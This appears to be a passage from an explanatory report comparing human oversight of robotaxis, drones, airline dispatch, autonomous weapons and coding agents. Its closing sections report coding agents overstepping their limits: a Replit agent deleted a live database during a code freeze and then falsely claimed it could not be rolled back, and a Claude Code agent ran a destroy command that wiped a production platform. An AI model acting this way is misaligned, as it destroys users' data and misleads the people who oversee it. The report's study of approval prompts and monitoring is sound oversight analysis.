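Suppose a robotaxi stops for a school bus, asks a remote assistant whether the bus is loading children, gets a wrong "no" and drives past. Passing the bus is legal in some places. Texas law required the Waymo car to stop on East Oltorf Street, but California generally exempts oncoming traffic on roads with two or more lanes each way. German drivers may pass a stopped bus with its hazard lights on, but only at walking pace. Britain has no equivalent duty to stop and relies mainly on general rules against careless driving. The comparison therefore assumes the car breaks whatever rule applies locally.

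| Place | Operator or nearest equivalent | Who faces the penalty | Position of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Whoever engaged the system, perhaps the company | The manufacturer, by a notice without a fine | Needs a licence and training, but no permit |
| Texas | The driving system | The owner or authorisation holder, by an ordinary citation | No specific duties |
| Germany | The technical supervisor, who isn't a driver | Depends on whether the supervisor, keeper or manufacturer failed in a duty | Acts as technical supervisor and must judge the manoeuvre |
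| Britain, once the scheme starts | The authorised entity and the licensed operator | Either company or both, by regulatory action | Works for the licensed operator |

In California, whether the assistant counts as a remote driver depends on how a court reads two definitions together. The state includes classifying objects in the dynamic driving task, so its definition of a remote driver, read literally, covers an assistant who classifies a bus, and that assistant would be driving without a permit. The DMV clearly didn't intend this, since it dropped the permit, reasoning that assistants don't perform the driving task. A court would probably accept the DMV's view, and the notice would go to the company either way.

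The outcome is simplest in Texas. Because the software illegally passed the bus, the company receives the citation and pays the fine, regardless of the assistant's mistake. When the real incident happened in January 2026, the state wasn't yet enforcing the authorisation requirement, so a citation under the new wording would have gone to the car's owner. The Texas DMV can go further and restrict or suspend an authorisation for unsafe operation, but only if the driving has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. Passing a bus while children are boarding might meet that standard, but the company would first get time to fix the problem. Cities and school districts can't impose their own rules on driverless cars, which helps explain why the Austin school district could only ask Waymo to stay off the road.

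Under German law, the car would instead have to propose a manoeuvre, such as passing the bus, and send the supervisor enough data to assess it. The supervisor would then be approving an action rather than answering a factual question, which makes the consequence of a mistake much clearer. If the images plainly showed children boarding, the supervisor breached a personal duty by approving the manoeuvre. If the images were too poor to judge, the supervisor should have refused, and the keeper and manufacturer would have to explain the poor data.

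Germany is therefore the only one of the four to give the assistant's decision a definite legal status before anything goes wrong. Its approach also carries the greatest risk of creating what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because a named individual is closest to the error. The condition about data gives that person some protection, though it may be hard to use when the company holds the recordings.

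A British regulator would have to examine both the car's question and the assistant's answer. If the car should have recognised the bus without help, the fault lies mainly with the authorised entity. If the assistant was badly trained, overloaded or looking at a poor screen, it lies mainly with the licensed operator. This division fits the Austin facts well, since the car's uncertainty and the assistant's wrong answer both contributed. When the same company holds both roles, the division doesn't affect who pays the fine, but it still affects what the regulator orders the company to fix.

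If the car had hit a child, the family would also need compensation, and the four laws differ more on this than on the ticket. In Germany, the keeper is liable without proof of fault, up to a statutory limit, and must carry insurance that also covers the supervisor. In Britain, a 2018 Act makes the insurer pay first when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, and the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. California requires companies to show that they can pay court judgments, with a minimum of $5 million for testing, and Texas requires liability cover. In both states, the family would generally have to prove carelessness or a defect unless the company settled. To prove either, they might need the recording of the assistant's answer, which the company holds.

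## Drones: from remote pilot to flight coordinator

Drones have never had anyone on board, so aviation regulators treat a person on the ground as the pilot. For small commercial drones in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) holds one person responsible for each flight. Its proposal for longer flights would eliminate the pilot's role and hold a company responsible, and the people watching the drones would not need a pilot certificate.

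### One pilot, one drone

The existing rule, Part 107, dates from 2016 and covers most non-recreational flights by drones under 55 pounds. Every flight needs a remote pilot in command, who must be at least 16 and hold a certificate based on aeronautical knowledge. The eCFR's *Part 107* makes this person directly responsible for the drone's operation and gives them "final authority" over it. Before take-off, the pilot checks the weather, airspace, people nearby and control link. The pilot must also make sure the drone won't endanger anyone if the link fails, for example by choosing a site where trees would stop it from flying away.

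Part 107 mentions an "operator" alongside the pilot and the owner but doesn't define the word. The FAA's general definition of "operate" includes using an aircraft, causing someone to use it and authorising its use. A surveying company and its pilot can therefore both operate the same drone, but only one person has the duties of the remote pilot.

Someone without a certificate may handle the controls if the remote pilot supervises directly and can take over immediately. A visual observer, who watches the drone and the sky around it, needs no certificate or training. The FAA (2016) reasoned that observers only tell the pilot what they see and have no power to act on it. When an airline pilots' group asked who would be responsible for a careless observer, the agency replied that whoever broke the rules would be liable, and that the pilot might be responsible too. Waymo's remote assistants also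 just report what they see, but the car acts on their answer without a pilot to question it first.

Part 107 doesn't require the pilot to fly by hand. *Autonomy is the New Opportunity for Part 107 Drone Operators*, by the drone maker Skydio, quotes the FAA's 2016 statement that the rule "will allow autonomous small UAS [unmanned aircraft system] operations". But during an automated flight, the pilot must still be able to change the drone's route or altitude, or order it to land immediately, according to FAA guidance reproduced by Rupprecht Law. The National Academies say this is because the pilot has to avoid collisions and give way to other aircraft, which a preprogrammed route doesn't do.

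The FAA bars anyone from being the remote pilot or visual observer for more than one drone at a time. It can waive this limit, and light shows in which one pilot launches hundreds of drones depend on these waivers. For ordinary flights, the agency wrote in 2016 that it considers flying a drone while purposely distracted by another task to be careless or reckless. Uber's decision to give one safety driver two jobs would have been hard to defend by that standard.

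### Part 108 and the missing pilot

Under Part 107, the pilot or an observer must be able to see the drone throughout the flight, so a company that wants to inspect 50 miles of power line from one office needs special permission. Zoldi, Hyer and Switzer note that US rules make the remote pilot the central figure, although technology is close to replacing people in every part of a drone flight.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, standing rules for flying drones of up to 1,320 pounds beyond visual line of sight, at or below 400 feet. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version entered White House review on 10 July and was still there on 3 December 2026. The FAA had until 7 December to issue the final rule, but the agency had published the proposal 11 months late. The duties in the final rule may differ from those proposed.

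The proposal divides the pilot's work among three parties. The operator, usually a company, holds the FAA's permission to fly and is responsible for safety and compliance. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) calls this a corporate responsibility model. Lower-risk flights need a permit, and larger or riskier operations need a certificate, which involves closer FAA oversight and a formal safety management system.

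The operator appoints an operations supervisor to run the whole programme. The supervisor is "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the company's drones, according to the FAA's explanation as quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025). Part 107 uses almost the same words for the pilot of a single drone. The supervisor may be in charge of dozens of flights at once and doesn't have to watch any of them.

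The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (beyond visual line of sight) describes a flight coordinator who directly oversees drone flights and intervenes if necessary to keep them safe. The coordinator could use buttons or a touchscreen to give simple commands, such as a new speed, altitude or heading, but the FAA would not permit designs that rely on steering with a joystick. The coordinator would have more power than Waymo's ordinary assistants, because they could redirect a drone without waiting for the drone to send a query.

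Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need a pilot certificate or an FAA medical examination. The coordinator would need five hours' experience with the same make and model of drone in the previous 12 months. Both would go through security checks and have limits on their working hours, including maximums of 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. California, by comparison, sets no fatigue rules for the remote assistants of driverless cars.

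The fact sheet lists the coordinator as a required position for certificated operators. But DroneXL reads the proposed text as requiring one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions do. On that reading, a drone could fly with nobody watching if the FAA accepted instructions that didn't require a coordinator. The manufacturer would have played a large part in deciding that the flight needed no human supervision, though it might never know about the flight.

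### Why the FAA would drop the certificate

The FAA mainly argues that drones increasingly depend on technology to fly safely, so the pilot's role has shrunk and will keep shrinking. A piloting test would cover work that nobody does. The agency also argues that Part 107 requires individuals to pass a test because many fly alone and might not otherwise know the rules. A company flying under Part 108 would have to train its staff and prove that its procedures work.

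The argument about training is fairly convincing. A company chooses the drones, the software, the shift pattern and the number of staff, and it can fix problems that an individual pilot can't. Making the company responsible also makes the person at the screen less likely to become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, the industry association AUVSI welcomes the two new positions because they clarify who is accountable.

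The argument about technology is weaker, because the coordinator is needed mainly when the technology fails. Bainbridge's point about plant operators also applies here, since five hours of watching uneventful flights prepares a coordinator poorly for one that goes wrong. Reactor operators, by contrast, must work regular shifts to keep their licences active. A delivery drone can do far less damage than a reactor, but a 1,320-pound drone weighs more than half as much as a small car and could fly over people.

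Without individual certificates, the FAA would also have fewer ways to deal with a careless coordinator. It can suspend a Part 107 pilot's certificate, and the suspension applies whichever company the pilot works for. A coordinator dismissed by one company could start work at another, although the security check might exclude someone with a criminal record. The company would at least have to record the names of the staff assigned to each flight, so investigators could find out who was on duty.

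Moving responsibility upward may also just move the crumple zone to the operations supervisor, who has "final authority" over a whole fleet and is an obvious person to blame, whether or not the company provided enough staff. The proposal also leaves the company's own role unclear. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the text uses "operator" inconsistently and asked the FAA to define it. The definition matters because a firm that hires a drone service, the service itself and the coordinator at the screen could each be said to operate the drone.

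### How many drones per coordinator

The proposal would end the limit of one drone per person without setting a new numerical limit. In *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, aviation lawyer Nilsson (2025) writes that a company may not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The FAA says it would judge plans to fly several drones case by case, while DroneXL reports that the manufacturer would set the limit. Experts consulted for Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* (notice of proposed rulemaking) found the proposal's treatment of supervision inconsistent. Permits would also cap a company's fleet size, but that cap is a poor guide to workload, since one coordinator or ten could be watching the same fleet.

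The reference to emergencies is the most useful part of the provision, given what happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut. Unlike cars, drones can't wait indefinitely for an answer. Suppose one coordinator is watching 20 drones when a storm arrives early, and spends 15 seconds choosing a safe landing place for each. The last drone waits almost five minutes. If its battery reserve is four minutes, it has to land by itself.

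The number of drones one coordinator can safely supervise therefore depends mostly on what each drone does when the coordinator doesn't respond. Twenty may be reasonable if each drone can find a clear landing place unaided, but even five may be too many if the coordinator has to choose the place. The manufacturer knows most about the drone's abilities and the operator knows most about the route, so the FAA has good reason to examine information from both before it approves a ratio.

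### Objections from drone companies and pilots

Many companies that already fly drones beyond visual line of sight have a pilot at the controls for part of the flight. The drone software company Aloft told the FAA that most such flights are "hybrid operations where automation and human control work together safely", and that companies had proved this under thousands of waivers. It wanted the rule to recognise visual observers and pilot intervention as safety measures in their own right. Industry groups also objected to losing the option of new Part 107 waivers without a clear way to move existing operations to Part 108, according to DLA Piper's October 2025 review of the comments.

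The FAA partly anticipates this objection. It describes Part 107 drones as relying heavily on hand flying, and Part 108 drones as heavier, more varied and more autonomous. This is a reason to have different rules for automated drones, but it doesn't show that every flight beyond the pilot's sight must be automated. An engineer inspecting a bridge, for example, may sensibly want to use a joystick to move a drone a few feet and look at a crack.

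A counter-proposal that DroneXL published in September 2025 would leave most of Part 108 unchanged and add a separate route for low-risk flights. A certificated remote pilot would remain responsible and would fly by hand or use a simple preprogrammed route. This seems better for small inspection firms, which have experienced pilots but may not be able to afford a new automated fleet. Canada has also kept the pilot's role. Furchtgott-Roth (2025), who largely supports the FAA's proposal, notes that Canada planned new certifications for both pilots and operators when it opened its airspace to these flights in November 2025.

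Pilots of crewed aircraft had a different complaint, about right of way. Under Part 107, a drone must give way to every other aircraft, and the remote pilot or an observer watches for them. Part 108 drones would give way to aircraft that broadcast their position electronically, mostly through the ADS-B system. In some areas, a crewed aircraft without such equipment would have to give way to the drone. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in the busiest controlled airspace, and over the most densely populated areas.

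A crop-dusting pilot flying low over a field would then have a duty to avoid a small drone that is hard to see. The drone would broadcast its position through another system, Remote ID, but DroneXL points out that crewed aircraft can't receive it. The pilot would therefore lack the information needed to avoid the drone. Jim McClay of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) said that pilots accept their responsibility to see and avoid others, and asked that the drone industry share it. FLYING reports that the airline pilots' union has similar fears.

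The argument for the FAA's proposal is that crewed aircraft rarely fly so low away from airports, and that a pilot can avoid the problem by fitting the equipment. In its formal comments (2025), AOPA calls the assumption about low-altitude traffic demonstrably inaccurate. Crop dusters, firefighting aircraft and medical helicopters work at these heights. The FAA received about 3,100 comments, more than half about right of way, and reopened the subject for comment in January 2026.

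This dispute is also about what happens to the remote pilot's duties. Part 108 would divide one of the most important, avoiding other aircraft, among the drone's detection equipment, a data service that keeps flights apart, and the pilot of the other aircraft. The coordinator could still intervene, but might not know about an aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position.

### Europe's remote pilot

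European Union law treats the operator and the remote pilot as separate roles and defines both. Under Regulation 2019/947, the "UAS operator" is any person or organisation that operates a drone or intends to. The EU's basic aviation regulation of 2018 defines the remote pilot as someone who flies the drone by hand or who monitors an automatic flight while "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time".

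A flight is an "autonomous operation" if the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The amount of automation doesn't matter, so a drone that plans its own route around every obstacle isn't flying autonomously in this sense if a pilot can still redirect it. A National Academies glossary uses "autonomous" similarly, but in 2016 the FAA applied it to flights that a pilot must be able to redirect.

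By the European definition, many of the FAA's flight coordinators would be remote pilots, because they would monitor the drone's course and could change its heading, with or without a joystick. The person watching 20 drones in a storm is a harder case. That coordinator has a working control for every drone and could change any one drone's heading "at any time", but couldn't do so for all 20 at once.

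When nobody can intervene in a drone's flight, European law places the responsibility on the operator. Autonomous flights aren't allowed in the EU's lowest-risk category, which requires no advance approval. In the next category, the operator must either designate a remote pilot or make sure someone or something properly takes on the pilot's responsibilities in every phase of the flight. Those responsibilities include checking the drone and the airspace beforehand, avoiding collisions with crewed aircraft, and ending the flight if continuing could be dangerous.

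A planner can do the checks before take-off. Only the drone can avoid a helicopter that appears later, because by definition no person can redirect the drone. The operator can assign that task to software but remains responsible for the decision to rely on it. This is a clearer answer than California gives for driverless cars, but an injured person may still have to show that the software was inadequate or the operator careless.

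### The airline dispatcher

Aviation already has a ground-based job with authority over flights, that of the aircraft dispatcher. At a US airline, a dispatcher plans routes and fuel, studies the weather and follows flights from an operations centre. Under FAA rules, the dispatcher and the captain are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. Both must believe the flight can be made safely before they sign the release, so either can stop it from leaving.

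After departure, the dispatcher monitors the flight, sends the crew safety information, and cancels or replans the flight if the dispatcher or the captain thinks it can't continue safely as planned. The captain commands the aircraft and has the final say in the air. If the dispatcher learns of an emergency first, the dispatcher tells the captain, finds out the captain's decision and has it recorded. The dispatcher acts alone only if they can't reach the captain, in which case they declare an emergency and take whatever action seems necessary.

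Dispatchers need an individual FAA certificate. In a footnote to the 2016 drone rule, the FAA quotes the federal statute that counts dispatchers as "airmen", along with pilots, mechanics and control-tower staff. The agency excluded visual observers from the airmen group because they can't act on what they see. That reasoning doesn't easily apply to a flight coordinator who can change a drone's heading.

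| Role | Power over the flight | FAA certificate | Aircraft at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot, Part 107 | Full control | Yes | One, without a waiver |
| Operations supervisor, proposed Part 108 | Final authority over the programme | No | Whole fleet |
| Flight coordinator, proposed Part 108 | Simple commands during flight | No | No fixed number |
| Airline dispatcher | Joint release, then advice and replanning | Yes | No fixed number |

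Waymo rejects the comparison with dispatchers for its remote assistants, but it suits flight coordinators better because coordinators watch flights in progress. However, a dispatcher can look after many flights partly because each one has a captain and usually a first officer, who notice problems and deal with the urgent ones. A coordinator has no crew to rely on, so it is odd that the coordinator would face the lighter requirements. Airlines normally can't schedule a dispatcher for more than 10 hours in a row, while the limit for a coordinator would be 14.

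The dispatcher's location matters too. Section 420 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 restricts dispatching from outside an airline's designated centres, and the FAA (2026) proposed rules in May to implement it. A dispatcher in a centre has colleagues, a supervisor and backup communications nearby. Part 108 coordinators would need the same support when something goes wrong, particularly if they're watching many drones.

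The signature is probably the part of the dispatch system most useful for other kinds of automation. It makes two people share responsibility for a specific decision at a specific time, when both have the same information and enough time to disagree. A coordinator who starts a shift with 20 drones already in the air has no such opportunity.

### Weapons that select their own targets

An armed drone can fly itself without choosing what to attack. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper sit in a ground station, often thousands of miles away, and select each target, even when an autopilot does most of the flying. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 therefore classifies weapons by who selects the targets.

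In this directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator is a person who operates a weapon system or the platform that carries it, so the word always refers to a human, never a company.

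A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen is semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself after launch. The Israeli Harpy, a small drone that circles over an area and dives into enemy radars, fits the definition of an autonomous weapon because its crew choose the area and the kind of target, and the Harpy finds the particular radar.

Under the directive, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person is watching and can stop it. The directive's term for this is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, and Human Rights Watch would say that the human is on the loop. Under the EU's civilian drone rules, a flight is not autonomous if a person can intervene in this way, so a defence official and a civil aviation inspector could disagree about whether the same machine is autonomous even if they agree on how it works.

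The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Anyone who authorises or directs the use of these weapons, or operates them, must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The duty thus covers the commander who approved the mission as well as the soldier who launched the weapon.

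Weapons must also complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't must stop or request more input from the operator. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before military use. Supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, because a person may be too slow to approve every shot at a group of incoming missiles.

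A person's approval may add little protection when there is so little time to decide. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile aimed at radars. A British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. As with the Waymo assistant in Michigan, the machine's next action depended on their answer. But the Waymo car could have waited safely, while waiting seemed dangerous to the Patriot crew because they believed they were about to be hit.

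### Meaningful human control

Critics of autonomous weapons want a stricter international standard than the Pentagon's. The British organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Supporters generally use it to mean that someone must understand the weapon and the situation well enough to judge an attack, and have the time and means to prevent a wrongful one. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on would not meet this standard.

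The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it argued that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, by reflexively approving each recommended strike. It also argued that the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and its use. Both arguments are sound, but the first is an objection to meaningless control, which Article 36 also opposes. The American wording is weak because it sets no minimum, so a government can decide for itself what is appropriate and will seldom find that it has fallen short.

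In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact test with two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The second, "tracing", requires at least one of those people to understand what the system can do and to recognise their own responsibility for what it does. Neither condition requires anyone to watch a screen when the weapon strikes.

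For example, a commander might send a radar-hunting drone with no communication link to circle for two hours over an area that contains only military radars. After an hour, an ambulance parks beside one of them. The drone detects radar signals but can't recognise an ambulance, so it fails the tracking condition once the ambulance becomes a reason not to attack. The tracing condition may still hold, because the commander knew about this limitation and chose the area and the two hours anyway.

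Almost all of the commander's control came from decisions made before launch. A shorter flight or a smaller area would have reduced the chance of an ambulance arriving. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended such limits on the types of target, duration and area of an attack. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. It is easier to check whether an attack stayed within limits on time and area than whether control was "meaningful", and these limits still work when the link fails. They help less if the commander's information was already wrong at launch.

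Governments have discussed the subject for over a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that added consultations in New York. In its 2025 draft text, the Geneva group tried to combine the rival terms by referring to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's mandate was to settle on elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a definition that nearly all the others accept.

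## Coding agents supervised through approval prompts

Reflexive approval is also a worry with coding agents, though the stakes are usually lower than with weapons. Many coding agents show an approval prompt, which asks the user for permission before the agent takes an action. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts. Either users have stopped reading the prompts or they have good reason to trust the agent, and there is evidence for both.

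### Seven chances to change one task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to stop an online shop from charging some customers twice. The developer can change the outcome at seven points:

1. Access: choosing which files, passwords and databases the agent can reach. An agent that can reach only a copy of the customer database can't damage the real one.
2. Permission rules: letting the agent run the shop's tests without asking, for example, but forbidding it to issue refunds.
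3. Instruction: asking for the cause and the smallest possible fix, so that the agent doesn't rewrite the whole payment system.
4. Plan: rejecting a proposal to delete duplicate orders before the agent acts on it.
5. Approval prompts: allowing or refusing single commands and file changes.
6. Interruption: stopping the agent partway through, or correcting it when it pauses to ask a question.
7. Review: reading the finished pull request, then merging it, rejecting it or asking for changes.

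The first four usually come before the agent has changed anything, so mistakes are easiest to prevent then. Reviewing the agent's work afterwards can't undo a refund it has already issued. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises interviews with developers that showed a similar range of oversight, from setting controls in advance and planning with the agent to watching it live and reviewing the result.

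Approval prompts can require far more decisions than other kinds of supervision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings in March 2026 required approval for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). The user can approve once, refuse, or click "don't ask again", which creates a permission rule that also covers commands the user hasn't seen.

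A prompt may also give the user very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in working products show a single line of raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. A developer can't tell from that prompt what the code will do.

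Users who tire of prompts can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that they have to configure each new capability. Users can also turn the prompts off. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user chose another setting. In auto mode, the classifier that checked Kai Zhou's overnight agent answers most prompts in the user's place, so access, rules and review matter more.

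### How users supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly a million actions by agents that customers ran on Anthropic's models. An AI model did much of the classifying because privacy limits kept the researchers from reading the data.

People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic had not yet released auto mode, so auto mode's classifier wasn't checking those actions. People also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience. The share of turns they interrupted, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it next stops, rose from 5% to about 9%.

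Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, because someone asked to approve every command can refuse a bad one without interrupting the agent. But the figures for automatic approval cover only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to approve everything automatically from the start.

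Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of careful supervision. In about a third of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. In one clear correction from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, a user asked for a change to a README file, the agent began installing software, and the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

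Somebody has to be watching to make a correction like that. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Bainbridge thought nobody could watch a quiet display for more than half an hour.

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% of stops were requests for approval or confirmation. These pauses help when the agent's instructions are unclear, but they don't protect against the agent confidently acting on a wrong assumption.

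### Inattention or justified trust

An approval rate of 97% is compatible with both explanations. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects only the dangerous commands approves 99.9% of prompts, and a user who rejects nothing approves 100%. Measuring how people respond to the dangerous prompts is more useful.

Anthropic tested approval prompts with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

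The experiment probably overstates how careless people are at work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But the decline during sessions is harder to dismiss, since the testers had just as little to lose at the beginning. It resembles the decline in Mackworth's clock test.

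Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make people review an agent's actions more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who had heard of incidents had nearly three times the odds of approving without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical,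 medical or operational harm also reported looking less closely at six of seven types of action. Some of them may have other safeguards, such as sandboxes, that would make quick approval more reasonable.

There is also good evidence that users' trust is justified. In the autonomy study, only 0.8% of the actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users also often reject plans, so they don't approve everything by reflex.

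Both explanations can be true of the same person. A developer may be right that nearly every command is harmless, and so stop reading the prompts, including the rare one for a harmful command. The developer's trust in the agent is then reasonable on average, but the prompts no longer ensure that a person reviews each command.

Many users have in effect reached this conclusion. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% had at some time turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed anything run through Python, which is close to allowing everything.

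*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* linked 80 of 290 reports of damaged files to automatic approval and 31 to prompts that didn't show what a command would do. These counts don't measure how often automatic approval causes damage, because people rarely report a session in which nothing broke.

Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, arguing that this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits when its agents run for longer, but the evidence on prompts supports its advice. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is consistent with the experiment, since a developer may read one important prompt a day more carefully than the fiftieth routine one.

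### Review of the finished work

A developer who skips the prompts can still read the finished code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. Output had roughly doubled by April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer also doubled.

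| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. People seem to have a limited capacity for careful review, and reviewers approved most of the extra work without comment. Supervising pull requests presents the same fan-out problem as supervising robotaxis.

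Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures should have risen if reviewers had been letting through many more bad changes. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are coarse and miss some defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The AI reviewers may also have caught mistakes that people no longer looked for.

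The case for trust is stronger for finished code than for single commands, because a team can usually reverse a bad change after merging it, while a command can delete data permanently.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. After nine days he told the agent to freeze the code. He later returned to find that it had deleted a database of business contacts, according to a press article reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

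Lemkin had instructed the agent not to make changes, but nothing enforced the freeze, since the agent could still write to the live database. He apparently wasn't watching when it deleted the data, and afterwards it falsely reported that he could not roll the database back. He recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025).

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. He also offered Lemkin a refund, according to NDTV. It was reasonable for Replit to accept the blame, since it supplied both the agent and the database and had not kept them apart.

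A case from February 2026 is better documented because Alexey Grigorev, who ran the agent, published a timeline of his mistakes. He works on DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes using Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file.

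Claude Code advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he put both in the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing servers as missing and began building duplicates. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and asked why it was creating them. The interruption limited the damage to some duplicates.

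Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the duplicates. To help it compare old and new, he gave it an archive from his old computer that contained the state file. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. The agent said it would run `terraform destroy` because deleting everything through Terraform would be simpler. This "looked logical" to him, so he let it continue.

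The command deleted the platform's servers, its automatic backups and a database holding two and a half years of students' work. The hosting company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

An approval prompt might not have saved the database. Grigorev had read the agent's announcement and agreed with it, and a prompt showing only `terraform destroy` would not have revealed the swapped file. Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for confirmation. That list would have been much more useful than the command alone, but by his account the command ran with automatic approval.

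Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault." The agent went beyond his instructions, but he had rejected advice that would have protected the platform and had given the agent the power to delete it. He now reviews every Terraform plan, runs destructive commands himself and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage.

### Amazon's "user error"

AWS had its own incident in December 2025, and public accounts of it conflict. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes that led to an outage. The newspaper's sources said the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon neither confirmed nor denied this, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out. The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage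 reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*).

Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and denied that AI was the cause. It said the interruption was brief and affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it.

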